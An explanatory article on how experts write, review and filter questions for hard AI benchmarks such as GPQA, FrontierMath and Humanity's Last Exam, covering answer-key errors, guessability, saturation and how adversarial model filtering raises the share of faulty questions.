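# How experts write and validate questions for hard AI benchmarks

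## Why hard benchmarks need experts to write and check them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run a model on the whole set and use its score to compare it with other models and sometimes with people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardized tests and describes how heavily the field has relied on them. Poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image benchmark, helped end it in 2012.

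Models' answers are graded against an answer key, which lists the answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct for each question. If the key is wrong, every model that answers that question correctly loses a point, and no one can tell from the final score.

For some years, the usual test for frontier models (the most capable at the time) was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2021 set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Frontier models now score above 90% on it, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The top scores are now too close together to distinguish the models, which researchers call saturation. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment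 of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning.

Score differences can stop reflecting ability well below 100%, and *KAIO* (2025), a paper on Korean-language tests, puts the threshold at about 80%. Above it, a gap such as 85% against 90% probably comes more from ambiguous questions and inconsistent labels than from ability. By then, strong models answer most of the sound questions correctly, so faulty questions make up a growing share of the rest. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb, and a more accurate answer key would raise it. New benchmarks can be saturated too. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Akhtar and colleagues measured how tightly the leading models' scores cluster on 60 widely used benchmarks and found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than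 five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The obvious remedy is to write harder questions, but verifying them is especially difficult. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that constructing and verifying such questions takes so much time and money that new benchmark versions struggle to keep pace with the models.

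### When the annotators know more than the researcher

Much of the data in machine learning comes from annotators, people paid to label pictures or sentences. Researchers can check their work by mixing in some items whose answers are already known and dropping anyone who keeps getting them wrong. This works because a researcher can recognise a cat or an angry product review as well as an annotator can.

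Non-experts can't reliably check questions that are hard enough to trouble a frontier model. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in the tail of hummingbirds. Almost nobody who commissions AI benchmarks could say whether the recorded answer is right. Being eminent in a field doesn't help much either. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers looked at some of the research-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and said they "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) quote this remark in *FrontierMath* as a sign of the problems' difficulty, but it is equally a sign that few people could have caught a mistake in them.

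Hiring another expert to check the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher can't judge the checker's verdict any better than the writer's answer. Trust in the benchmark has to come from how the checking was set up, which the researcher can judge. This includes whether the checker saw the key before answering, whether two people who never spoke reached the same result, and whether anyone lost money for being careless.

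Typically, an expert called the question writer drafts the question, records the correct answer (the key) and explains why it is correct (the rationale). An expert validator from the same field then solves or reviews the question. A non-expert validator, who is skilled in a different field, may also try to answer it with web access. If such people usually fail even with time to search, the question counts as Google-proof. Some benchmark makers add a model filter, which rejects any draft that chosen AI models answer correctly. Some pay an error bounty to people who report mistakes, and some keep a held-out set of questions private so that developers cannot train models on it. This work is mainly meant to catch key errors, which are questions whose recorded answer is wrong or whose wording leaves no single right answer.

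### Four properties that come apart

Together, these steps are meant to establish that a question's answer key is correct, that other experts can agree on the key, that outsiders cannot look the answer up, and that current models fail the question. Each of these properties needs its own evidence, though a benchmark's announcement can easily give the impression that they are all one thing called quality.

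If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, just like a model that has no idea. A question that every model fails is therefore either hard or broken, and the failures alone don't show which. If anything, they should raise suspicion, because models are more likely to fail a broken question than a sound one. FrontierMath turned out to be both hard and faulty. No model solved more than 2% of it at launch, and in 2026 its makers addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

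The same problem arises when people outside the field fail a question. If a physicist spends an afternoon on a chemistry question and disagrees with the answer key, either the physicist or the key could be wrong.

Being hard to look up also doesn't guarantee that a question is hard for models, or vice versa. HLE identified questions that models answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then audited them by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled non-experts with web access answered only about a third correctly, but frontier models now correctly answer about 96% of its best-known subset.

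Agreement and correctness are the most closely related pair, and agreement is reasonable but imperfect evidence of correctness. Experts who learned from the same textbooks can share a mistake, and a reviewer who reads a confident rationale first may go along with it. Reviewers can also fail to agree on a correct answer. The HLE paper reports several cases in which only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. HLE also includes questions drawn from contributors' own experiments, and external reviewers often cannot verify those answers from the literature. An answer without agreement may well be right, but anyone relying on the benchmark has to take the writer's word for it, so agreement is worth establishing for its own sake.

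The four also differ in how long they last. A correct answer key mostly stays correct, but a finding that current models fail holds only for the time of testing, and for the benchmarks below it soon stopped being true.

### GPQA, FrontierMath and HLE

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, appeared in November 2023. David Rein and seven co-authors, most of them at New York University, collected 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer options. Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as harder and of higher quality. Besides ranking models, Rein and colleagues wanted material for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In such experiments, a non-expert judges whether a model's answer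 is right, perhaps with the help of a second model arguing the other side, and the researcher compares the verdict with the answer key. The result is informative only if the key is right and the non-expert couldn't have found the answer alone with a search engine. Rein and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into human checks, in which experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34% (guessing would give 25%).

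Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath a year later, on November 8, 2024, to measure mathematical reasoning at research level. More than 60 mathematicians contributed hundreds of unpublished problems, in fields ranging from computational number theory to algebraic geometry and category theory. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are whole numbers or mathematical objects such as matrices, which a script can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the benchmark has held 338 problems since June 2026, with 295 in the base set (Tiers 1–3) and 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. All but twelve are private.

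Although FrontierMath is private, OpenAI funded it, commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see most of the solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other solutions, which lets it check whether this access gives OpenAI's models an advantage. Before the 2026 update, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on the two sets of problems. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 53 problems held out in Tiers 1–3 and 20 in Tier 4, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

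HLE is the broadest of the three. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, and 9% in the humanities and social sciences. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed. About three-quarters of the questions are exact-match, which means the model must produce a short string or number; the others are multiple-choice with five or more options. Around 14% include an image. The preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), described it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version that *Nature* published a year later dropped the word "final" and used only the initials as the name. Both versions say the benchmark is meant to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for how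 models compare with experts.

The three teams chose different checks.

| Check | GPQA | FrontierMath | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model filter on drafts | No | Not among the announced checks | Yes, before any human review |
| Review by other experts | Two expert validators answer each question | Mathematicians review each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty | One to three reviews, then an approval round; reviewers need not verify the whole rationale |
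| Test of whether outsiders can find the answer | Three non-expert validators per question, with web access | No; problems must be new and unpublished | No human test; models with and without search, then a manual audit |
| Protection against guessing | Four options | Reviewers look for less than a 1% chance of a correct guess | Exact-match answers, or at least five options |
| Second look at a sample | No separate step | Second reviews of a random subsample | Two audits of 200 questions each |
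| Error bounty | No | Yes | Yes, after release |
| Held-out questions | No | Nearly all problems private; some also withheld from OpenAI | A private set beside the public one |

GPQA and HLE differ most in what they required of human experts. GPQA's validators had to answer each question themselves, which tests agreement directly. HLE's reviewers mainly judged whether a question met the guidelines, and the HLE paper says this limitation was the reason for the bounty. It is hard to see how HLE's makers could have had experts independently solve all 13,000 drafts that reached review, in over a hundred subjects. Even so, a reader should put less weight on "expert-reviewed" for HLE than for GPQA.

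### Scores at launch and in late 2026

| Benchmark | Score around launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (Claude 2, a model of July 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% (best of six models, November 2024) | 97.6% on Tier 4, version 2 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| HLE | 8.0% (o1, January 2025, without tools) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026, with tools) |

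The early GPQA figure comes from Epoch AI, and the two September scores come from the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, got nearly the same result on GPQA Diamond. Its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the one-point lead is about two questions. GPQA Diamond is now roughly as limited for ranking models as MMLU was when its successors appeared. The high scores are less of a problem for oversight experiments, which need a model that knows more than its supervisor.

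The two scores in the FrontierMath row are not directly comparable, because the launch score covers the whole benchmark as it stood in 2024, while the latest covers only Tier 4, the hardest tier, after the corrections. The latest score, 97.6%, corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on Tier 4 before the corrections, and some of the rise since then must come from corrected answer keys rather than stronger models. Judging by scores on the corrected version alone, where Claude Opus 5 reached 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%, most of the rise still comes from stronger models.

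Tools, which the models tested at HLE's launch did not have, explain little of the higher scores since then. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current record holder, scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Vellum, a software company that compiles such results. It is harder to rule out an effect from the 2,500 public questions, which have been available to every developer since release. The HLE paper lists later models separately from those tested at launch for this reason.

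HLE still separates models. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on both GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath but trailed it by nearly eight points on HLE, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported a score nine points above the previous record. HLE's makers plan for researchers to move to HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, once models reach what they call the noise ceiling, the score beyond which errors in the answer key hide any further progress. That ceiling depends on how many of the 2,500 answers in the key are wrong.

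## Writing questions that have one answer and cannot be guessed

The writer of a question may word it so that two experts read it differently, or choose an answer that a model can guess. A benchmark's makers can prevent some of these flaws before review, mainly through their choice of writers and their rules on what counts as an answer.

### Hired, invited or open to anyone

For GPQA, Rein and colleagues hired contractors who had PhDs in the relevant sciences or were working towards one. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, used a more elaborate process for *Xpertbench* (2026), which needed tasks from working professionals in fields such as finance, law and medicine. It recruited them through direct registration, referrals and outside vendors, and required at least three years of practical experience. Candidates sat an exam in their field and then wrote a trial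 task under the same instructions as the real work. A senior annotator reviewed the trial task and could return or reject it. The trial seems more useful than the exam, since a good lawyer may still write poor questions.

Benchmark makers who hire experts can, in principle, choose the mix of subjects. GPQA covers three sciences because its makers recruited experts in those three. XpertBench has a more lopsided mix, with only 75 of its 1,346 tasks in healthcare and 329 in education, even though its experts hold 163 medical licences.

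Epoch AI invited people to write questions for FrontierMath. Besiroglu and colleagues list professors, Fields medalists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers among the contributors. For the last batch of hard problems, Epoch AI gathered 30 mathematicians for a weekend in May 2025 and split them into groups of six, according to Scientific American. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss problems only over the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems.

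FrontierMath invited eminent people and still had to correct errors later. This doesn't mean that inviting people works worse than hiring them, because a writer has many more chances to make a mistake in a problem that takes a specialist days to solve than in a GPQA question.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced an open call for HLE questions in September 2024. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, from CAIS, strongly encouraged writers to have five years in a technical industry job or be at least a PhD student, but anyone could submit. While preparing the project, CAIS had found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models. Its rule of thumb for writers was that a question is probably too easy if a randomly selected undergraduate can understand what it is asking.

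Most people whose questions were accepted were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The affiliations listed in the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, also include a high school, a dance education business and a honey and beekeeping consultancy. Classical ballet is among the fifty most common subjects. A hiring plan would probably not have produced questions on ballet, and this breadth is the best argument for an open call.

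One drawback is that HLE's makers can only choose from the questions people send. They say they wanted to emphasise mathematics, but it is probably the largest subject partly because mathematicians find it easier than historians to write questions with short, indisputable answers. Writers could also submit as many questions as they liked. CAIS offered co-authorship and prizes for accepted questions, and promised to place writers with more accepted questions higher in the author list.

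With an open call, a benchmark's makers learn who writes bad questions only after the questions arrive. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that in a first audit, HLE's makers looked for common features of imprecise questions, such as a writer with a low acceptance rate. ByteDance's trial task is meant to identify such writers before they contribute anything.

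### What a writer hands in for HLE

A submission to HLE contains the question, the answer key, a detailed rationale, a subject, and the writer's name and institution. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a list of options with the correct one marked.

A reviewer who disagrees with the answer key can look in the rationale for the step they dispute. In fields such as psychology and philosophy, reviewers usually checked that the rationale cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. Writers gave their name and institution for accountability, though they could stay anonymous in the published author list. They also picked their own subject labels, so any count of HLE's questions by subject depends on the judgment of a thousand people.

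Many of HLE's rules on precision appear in the preprint's instructions to reviewers. A question must have one objectively correct answer, and that answer must be known or solvable. Writers must explain non-standard jargon, give numerical answers to at most two or three decimals, and date questions about law ("as of 2024"), because laws change. They may not ask about what is ethical. They also may not ask for a proof or an explanation, because no short answer key can settle whether a response is right.

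The limit on decimals did not solve the problem of rounding. In their first audit, HLE's makers found that imprecise questions also often relied on rounded values. Two chemists who both solve a problem correctly can round at different steps and get different third decimals.

The originality rules allow new work, non-trivial combinations of published facts, and results from unpublished research. Writers can reuse questions from exams they have set if the public has no access to them. Allowing unpublished results is hard to reconcile with the rule that other experts in the field should accept the answer.

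HLE also asked for questions that a quick search could not answer. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the instructions for the second round of review count an answer as "found online" only if a simple search finds it, and they allow answers that appear in a research paper, journal or book. GPQA's test, which used non-expert validators, was stricter.

CAIS banned questions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and all questions on virology. The ban keeps hazardous material out of a public dataset, but it also means a high HLE score is not direct evidence about a model's abilities in those areas.

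### One published question, checked against the rules

HLE's makers published the hummingbird question from the previous section as one of a handful of samples. The question states that hummingbirds are the only birds in their order with a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the flat sheet of tendon where a particular tail muscle attaches. It then asks how many paired tendons this bone supports, and tells the reader to answer with a number.

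The question plainly meets most of the rules. Its anatomical terms are standard and place the bone exactly. The answer is a single number that doesn't depend on taste, and few undergraduates would understand the question. You can't tell from the wording alone whether a quick search would find the answer.

The phrase "paired tendons" makes the question ambiguous. If each tendon on the left has a partner on the right, one anatomist may count the two as one pair and another may count them as two tendons. The bone is also one of a pair, so "this bone" could mean the one on the left or both together. Two experts who agree about the anatomy could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of two, and only one would match the key. The writer could have prevented this by adding a phrase such as "counting one side of the body only".

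Another sample question, on Biblical Hebrew, asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms "based on the latest research" into a medieval tradition of pronunciation. It names four scholars, which helps, but gives no date. It should have one for the same reason a legal question should, because scholarship also changes.

### The chance of a lucky guess

The answer format determines how much a model can score without knowing anything.

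| Format | Where it appears | Chance of a blind guess | How graders check a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | GPQA | 25% | Compare the chosen option with the key |
| Five or more options | About a quarter of HLE | 20% or less | A language model compares it with the key |
| Exact match | The rest of HLE | Depends on how many answers are plausible | A language model compares it with the key, allowing for equivalent forms |
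| Computed number or object | FrontierMath | Under 1%, by design | A script compares it with the known solution |

If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. By this formula, a model that scores 50% on a four-option test can answer only about a third of the questions without guessing. Claude 2's 35% on GPQA Diamond corresponds to about 13%. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so the formula probably overstates the share they can answer without guessing.

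Guessing also adds noise to scores. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a blind guesser would get about 50 right on average, but could plausibly get anywhere from 38 to 61 (19% to 31%).

The same arithmetic applies to the launch scores on HLE. About 600 of HLE's 2,500 questions are multiple-choice. If all of them had five options, a blind guesser would get 120 right, or 4.8% of the benchmark, without attempting any exact-match questions. The HLE paper gives scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three scored below the blind guesser, probably because HLE's makers had used these models to filter the drafts, which removed many questions the models happened to get right. The paper warns against treating small changes near zero as progress. It also reports higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on exact-match ones, as one would expect.

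### Clues in the options

The answer options can help a test-taker guess. One of HLE's sample questions describes a random process on graphs (networks of points joined by lines). The test-taker must choose which of five classes of graphs is "well-behaved", meaning that every graph in the class meets a certain condition. One option is the class of all connected graphs, and three others are subsets of it. If the large class were well-behaved, those three would be too, and the question would have four correct answers. A test-taker can therefore rule out the large class without understanding the random process, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

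*Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, a post by a contributor with one accepted question in materials science, proposes replacing a random option with "none of the above" in some questions. A model that chose that option would then have to produce the right answer unaided. Models could rely less on the right answer being listed, but grading would need a second step.

Answer options can also change what a question means. HLE's makers explain that some of their multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed answers, and that some outside reviewers instead looked for sources supporting the keyed answer as a standalone claim. Writers can use this format to ask about matters where no answer is certain, but the keyed answer is then correct only relative to the other options, and writers should state this in the question.

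### Exact match and "guessproof" answers

A language model judges answers to the exact-match questions in HLE. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal, and numbers within a small margin of error. In one published example, the judge uses a trigonometric identity to show that a model's formula equals the one in the answer key, although the two look quite different. A character-by-character comparison would have marked the response wrong.

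Questions without answer options can still be guessed. The hummingbird question has an exact-match answer, but it is presumably a small whole number. If ten values seem plausible, a guess has about a 10% chance of being right, compared with 20% on a five-option question.

FrontierMath requires its problems to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Even if all candidate answers were equally plausible, a problem would need more than a hundred of them. Because anyone guessing would try 0, 1 and 2 first, FrontierMath's writers aim for answers that are large numbers or complicated objects. According to Epoch AI, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, which often returns an integer or an expression in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics.

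The 1% chance of guessing correctly applies to a single attempt. Some published results count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and eight different guesses with a 1% chance each would include the right answer about 8% of the time.

Writers have not applied the rule against guessable answers evenly. One FrontierMath contributor, commenting on the 2025 post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, recalled treating it as a critical constraint on every problem, but reported that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully internalised it. The commenter also thought the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were. Besiroglu and colleagues had reviewers check specifically for guessability, but on this evidence some guessable problems probably got through.

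### What a short answer does to the question

Even when an answer cannot be guessed, a model may be able to find it with a shortcut. For example, a problem might ask for the number of arrangements of 500 objects under some complicated rule. A model with access to Python could count the arrangements for two, three and four objects, find a formula that fits, and apply it to 500. The result may have hundreds of digits, too many to guess, but the model has not proved the formula and may be unable to explain why it holds. FrontierMath's reviewers also look for shortcuts of this kind. Besiroglu and colleagues write only that shortcuts "generally" cannot replace understanding, which seems appropriately cautious.

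The post on FrontierMath results argues that the trouble starts earlier, because problems with numerical answers tend to demand less creativity than proofs. Its author, a former Olympiad silver medalist who has helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, saw no theoretical reason for this but found, as did other problem writers, that creative ones were surprisingly hard to produce. In the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly in the time allowed.

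As evidence that FrontierMath had the same weakness, the post noted that OpenAI's o3-mini, using Python, had solved 32% of FrontierMath's problems, yet in the author's own trials it did worse on school contests that ask for proofs than the author had in ninth grade. This comparison is shaky because the two sets of problems went to differently equipped systems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public version could, and Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave a score of 11%. The testimony from people who have tried to write these problems about how hard it is doesn't depend on the comparison.

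Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, came to a similar view of shortcuts while writing questions for HLE. In a blog post also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Ardito describes submitting only questions whose answer was a single integer. Models sometimes reached the right integer through wrong or nonsensical reasoning. HLE's guidelines encourage writers to change the question in such cases, for example by adding options. Ardito tried rewriting questions so that the natural guess would be wrong. This worked only once, and the rewritten question was one of the two that HLE accepted. Requiring long calculations worked no better, because the models often found an elegant way to avoid them.

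Questions on obscure topics were more successful. None of the questions on Galois theory, a standard topic in algebra, stumped the models, but some on Ardito's doctoral subject, modular representation theory, did. Ardito stresses that the doctoral material was less common but not necessarily harder, and suspects that the models had seen far less of it in training. A writer who needs a short answer that models get wrong may find it easier to ask about a rare topic than a deep one.

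The need for a checkable answer also rules out some kinds of statement. This is clearest in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection of unsolved problems for which writers supply a program that checks proposed solutions, as 3Blue1Brown describes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that often only one side of a conjecture is usable, because a program can confirm that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. Writers for the main benchmark have more freedom because they already know the answer. They can ask, for example, for the largest size at which an object exists. Formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line, would avoid the restriction, and in a note published by Epoch AI, a mathematician hopes for companion benchmarks built on them.

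A question with a computable answer can still be faulty. The first of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained a formula that relied on a set of prime numbers. As written, that set was probably infinite, which made the problem meaningless. A reader who wrote a post about the problem spotted the fault in about five minutes, but the problem had by then been public for four months. The problem's writer thanked the reader and corrected the formula, while noting that models seemed to have inferred the intended meaning from context. A script that compares a submitted integer with the answer key cannot detect this kind of mistake, because the key may be correct for the question the writer meant to ask.

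### Training writers and limiting their share

Because of the limits of short answers, XpertBench uses professional tasks instead. Before writing anything, each expert was trained on how a professional task differs from an exam question. The expert then described a work situation, the background knowledge it required and the output a client or employer would expect, and supplied a reference answer. Graders score responses against a checklist instead of a single key. ByteDance's reviewers kept tasks that are typical and frequent in a profession and dropped edge cases, whereas Ardito felt drawn to rare topics.

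Each expert could submit at most three prompts, so the 1,346 tasks needed at least 449 writers. ByteDance reports engaging more than 1,000, so the average was well below the limit. The cap was meant to promote diversity, but it also limits the damage from a careless writer to three tasks. An HLE writer with a recurring misconception could have repeated it in dozens of submissions. However, three prompts are too few to establish much of a track record, so the makers of a capped benchmark can't rely on acceptance rates to find weak writers and have to screen them well at the start.

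## Testing draft questions against AI models

A question can follow every rule on wording and answer format and still be easy for current models. Some benchmark makers therefore test each draft on a few models before any person reviews it, and reject the draft if the models answer correctly. This filter is inexpensive, but it also changes which questions end up in the benchmark, sometimes for the worse.

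### Writing questions to fool a model

The method comes from research on language understanding, where models were catching up with human scores on some new benchmarks within a year. In response, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had crowdworkers write questions against a live model. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement about a short passage is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. Workers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. They earned a bonus if the model misclassified their statement and other people confirmed the target label.

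One passage described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly accepted the statement. Three people then checked the example. Two agreed with the worker that the statement was definitely incorrect, and one chose "neither".

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four language tasks. Contributors looked for examples that a model would get wrong but another person would get right, and organisers could start a new round whenever the models improved. A new round of the inference task used two models with different architectures so that the questions would be less tailored to one model's weaknesses.

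HLE cites both projects as predecessors, but its answers take a specialist to check, whereas any careful reader can check a statement about melee weapons. HLE therefore had a much weaker safeguard against questions that models appear to fail only because the answer key is wrong.

### Early objections

Filtering is unfair to the model used as the filter. The model used in the first round of Adversarial NLI scored 0% on that round's test set, because the set contained only questions it had got wrong. In the second round, a group of RoBERTa models served as the filter and scored 19% on that round's test set. BERT, an older model, scored 33%, about what guessing would give. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, with 91% to BERT's 86%.

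Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with 18 models and four existing datasets, using one model at a time as the filter. They trained simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the questions, removed those the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process on the rest. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

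The scores were so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the ranking depended heavily on which model had been used to filter the questions. When Phang and colleagues filtered with a version of a model they were ranking, almost every model dropped in the ranking and none rose.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected to the incentives that this filtering creates. A developer's model can beat the filter model by making different mistakes, even if it doesn't make fewer, because the benchmark leaves out questions that the filter model got right and the new model might get wrong. Filtering can also leave whole skills untested if the filter model has already mastered them. Bowman, who later co-authored GPQA, and Dahl concluded that finding questions on which current models fail is "neither necessary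 nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

### HLE's filter, step by step

HLE tested each draft automatically before the writer submitted it. Drafts with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only drafts went to those four models plus o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images. Each model gave its reasoning and a final answer, and GPT-4o judged that answer against the answer key.

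An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. If six models choose at random among five options, there is a 26% chance that all six are wrong and a 66% chance that at most one is right. Without the allowance, the filter would therefore reject about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions that no model could answer except by guessing. But with it, a question can also pass when one model does know the answer.

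These rules come from the methods section of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. For multiple-choice questions, the main text instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two rules can conflict. If one of four models correctly answers an image question with five options, the average is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing. The question then passes under the methods section but fails under the main text. The methods section probably describes what happened more accurately, because it gives the rule as an instruction to writers.

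| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged | More than 70,000 | – |
| Submissions that defeated the models | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 | 46% |
| Public questions | 2,500 | 42% |

HLE's makers based the first percentage on attempts. A writer who tested five versions of a question presumably made five attempts, so the share of distinct questions that passed was probably higher than 19%. The last percentage is not a pure acceptance rate, since HLE also has a private set.

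The filter sometimes passed questions for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The reviewer instructions in the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* warn that automatic grading sometimes marked correct responses wrong, and ask reviewers to double-check that the models had really failed. They also mention that models often answered correctly once someone had improved the mathematical typesetting or converted an image to text. In the second round of review, reviewers were to give low scores to questions that were hard only because the models had no calculator and could not run code.

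### What GPQA and FrontierMath did

Rein and colleagues tested GPQA's questions on people and did not filter them against models. Claude 2's score of 35% on GPQA Diamond is therefore more informative than a launch score on HLE, which excluded questions that models got right.

The checks that Epoch AI announced for the original FrontierMath problems do not include filtering out questions that models could answer, so the launch score of under 2% was mainly due to the problems' difficulty and to errors in some of them. For Tier 4, mathematicians at a weekend meeting in May 2025 competed for prize money by writing problems that they could solve and OpenAI's o4-mini could not, according to Scientific American. This was adversarial collection, as in Dynabench, but it targeted one company's model. Early Tier 4 comparisons between OpenAI's models and those of other companies may therefore have been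 slightly unfair to OpenAI.

### How filtering concentrates wrong answers

The most serious problem with a model filter is that it removes sound questions much more often than faulty ones. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose writers produce 10,000 drafts, and 500 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the 9,500 sound drafts, so 1,900 of those survive the filter. On a faulty draft, a model's answer is marked correct only if it matches the writer's wrong answer. If this happens 2% of the time, 490 faulty drafts survive. The filtered set has 2,390 questions, so filtering has raised the share with wrong keys from 5% to about 20%.

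In general, if *e* is the share of drafts with wrong keys, *s* the share of sound drafts that the models solve, and *m* the share of wrong keys that they match, then the error rate after filtering is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)].

The rate rises steeply as the models improve:

| Sound drafts the models solve | Sound drafts left | Faulty drafts left | Share with wrong keys |
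|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 490 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 490 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 490 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 490 | 51% |

A benchmark maker who repeats last year's process with this year's models should therefore expect a less accurate answer key, even with the same writers. Human review after the filter can correct this, but it has to be accurate. In the 80% case, reviewers would have to find about 390 of the 490 wrong keys, without rejecting any sound questions, to get back to the original 5% error rate.

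Adversarial NLI provides real data on this effect, because other people checked the examples on which the model and the writer disagreed. These disagreements made up 18.5% of all examples, but at least two other people confirmed the writer's label on only 9.5% of all examples, so about half of the apparent model failures were unconfirmed. The confirmed share of disagreements fell from 62% in the first round to 49% in the second and third, when the writers faced stronger models. This fall is consistent with the calculation, though the writers also had more tries in the later rounds, and some of the unconfirmed labels may have been right.

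Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered existing questions. Five crowdworkers had labelled each question in two of their datasets. The stronger the filter model, the less those workers had agreed on the questions that remained. They could not tell how many of these questions were mislabelled, how many were ambiguous and how many were just difficult. They noted that filtering with several models might be fairer to each model but would not solve this problem, because filtering with any of the models they tried had disproportionately kept questions with low agreement.

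### Trying again until the models fail

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, a writer who submits it once will probably have it rejected. If the writer submits it ten times, there is a 65% chance that the model will fail at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The question then appears to be too hard for the model, although the model usually solves it.

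Small changes to the wording can have the same effect, and a writer may make them in good faith. HLE sensibly advised writers to change questions that models had got right through faulty reasoning, but each new version also gives the models another chance to answer wrongly. HLE logged more than five attempts for every submission that passed, though some of those attempts must have been on questions that writers abandoned.

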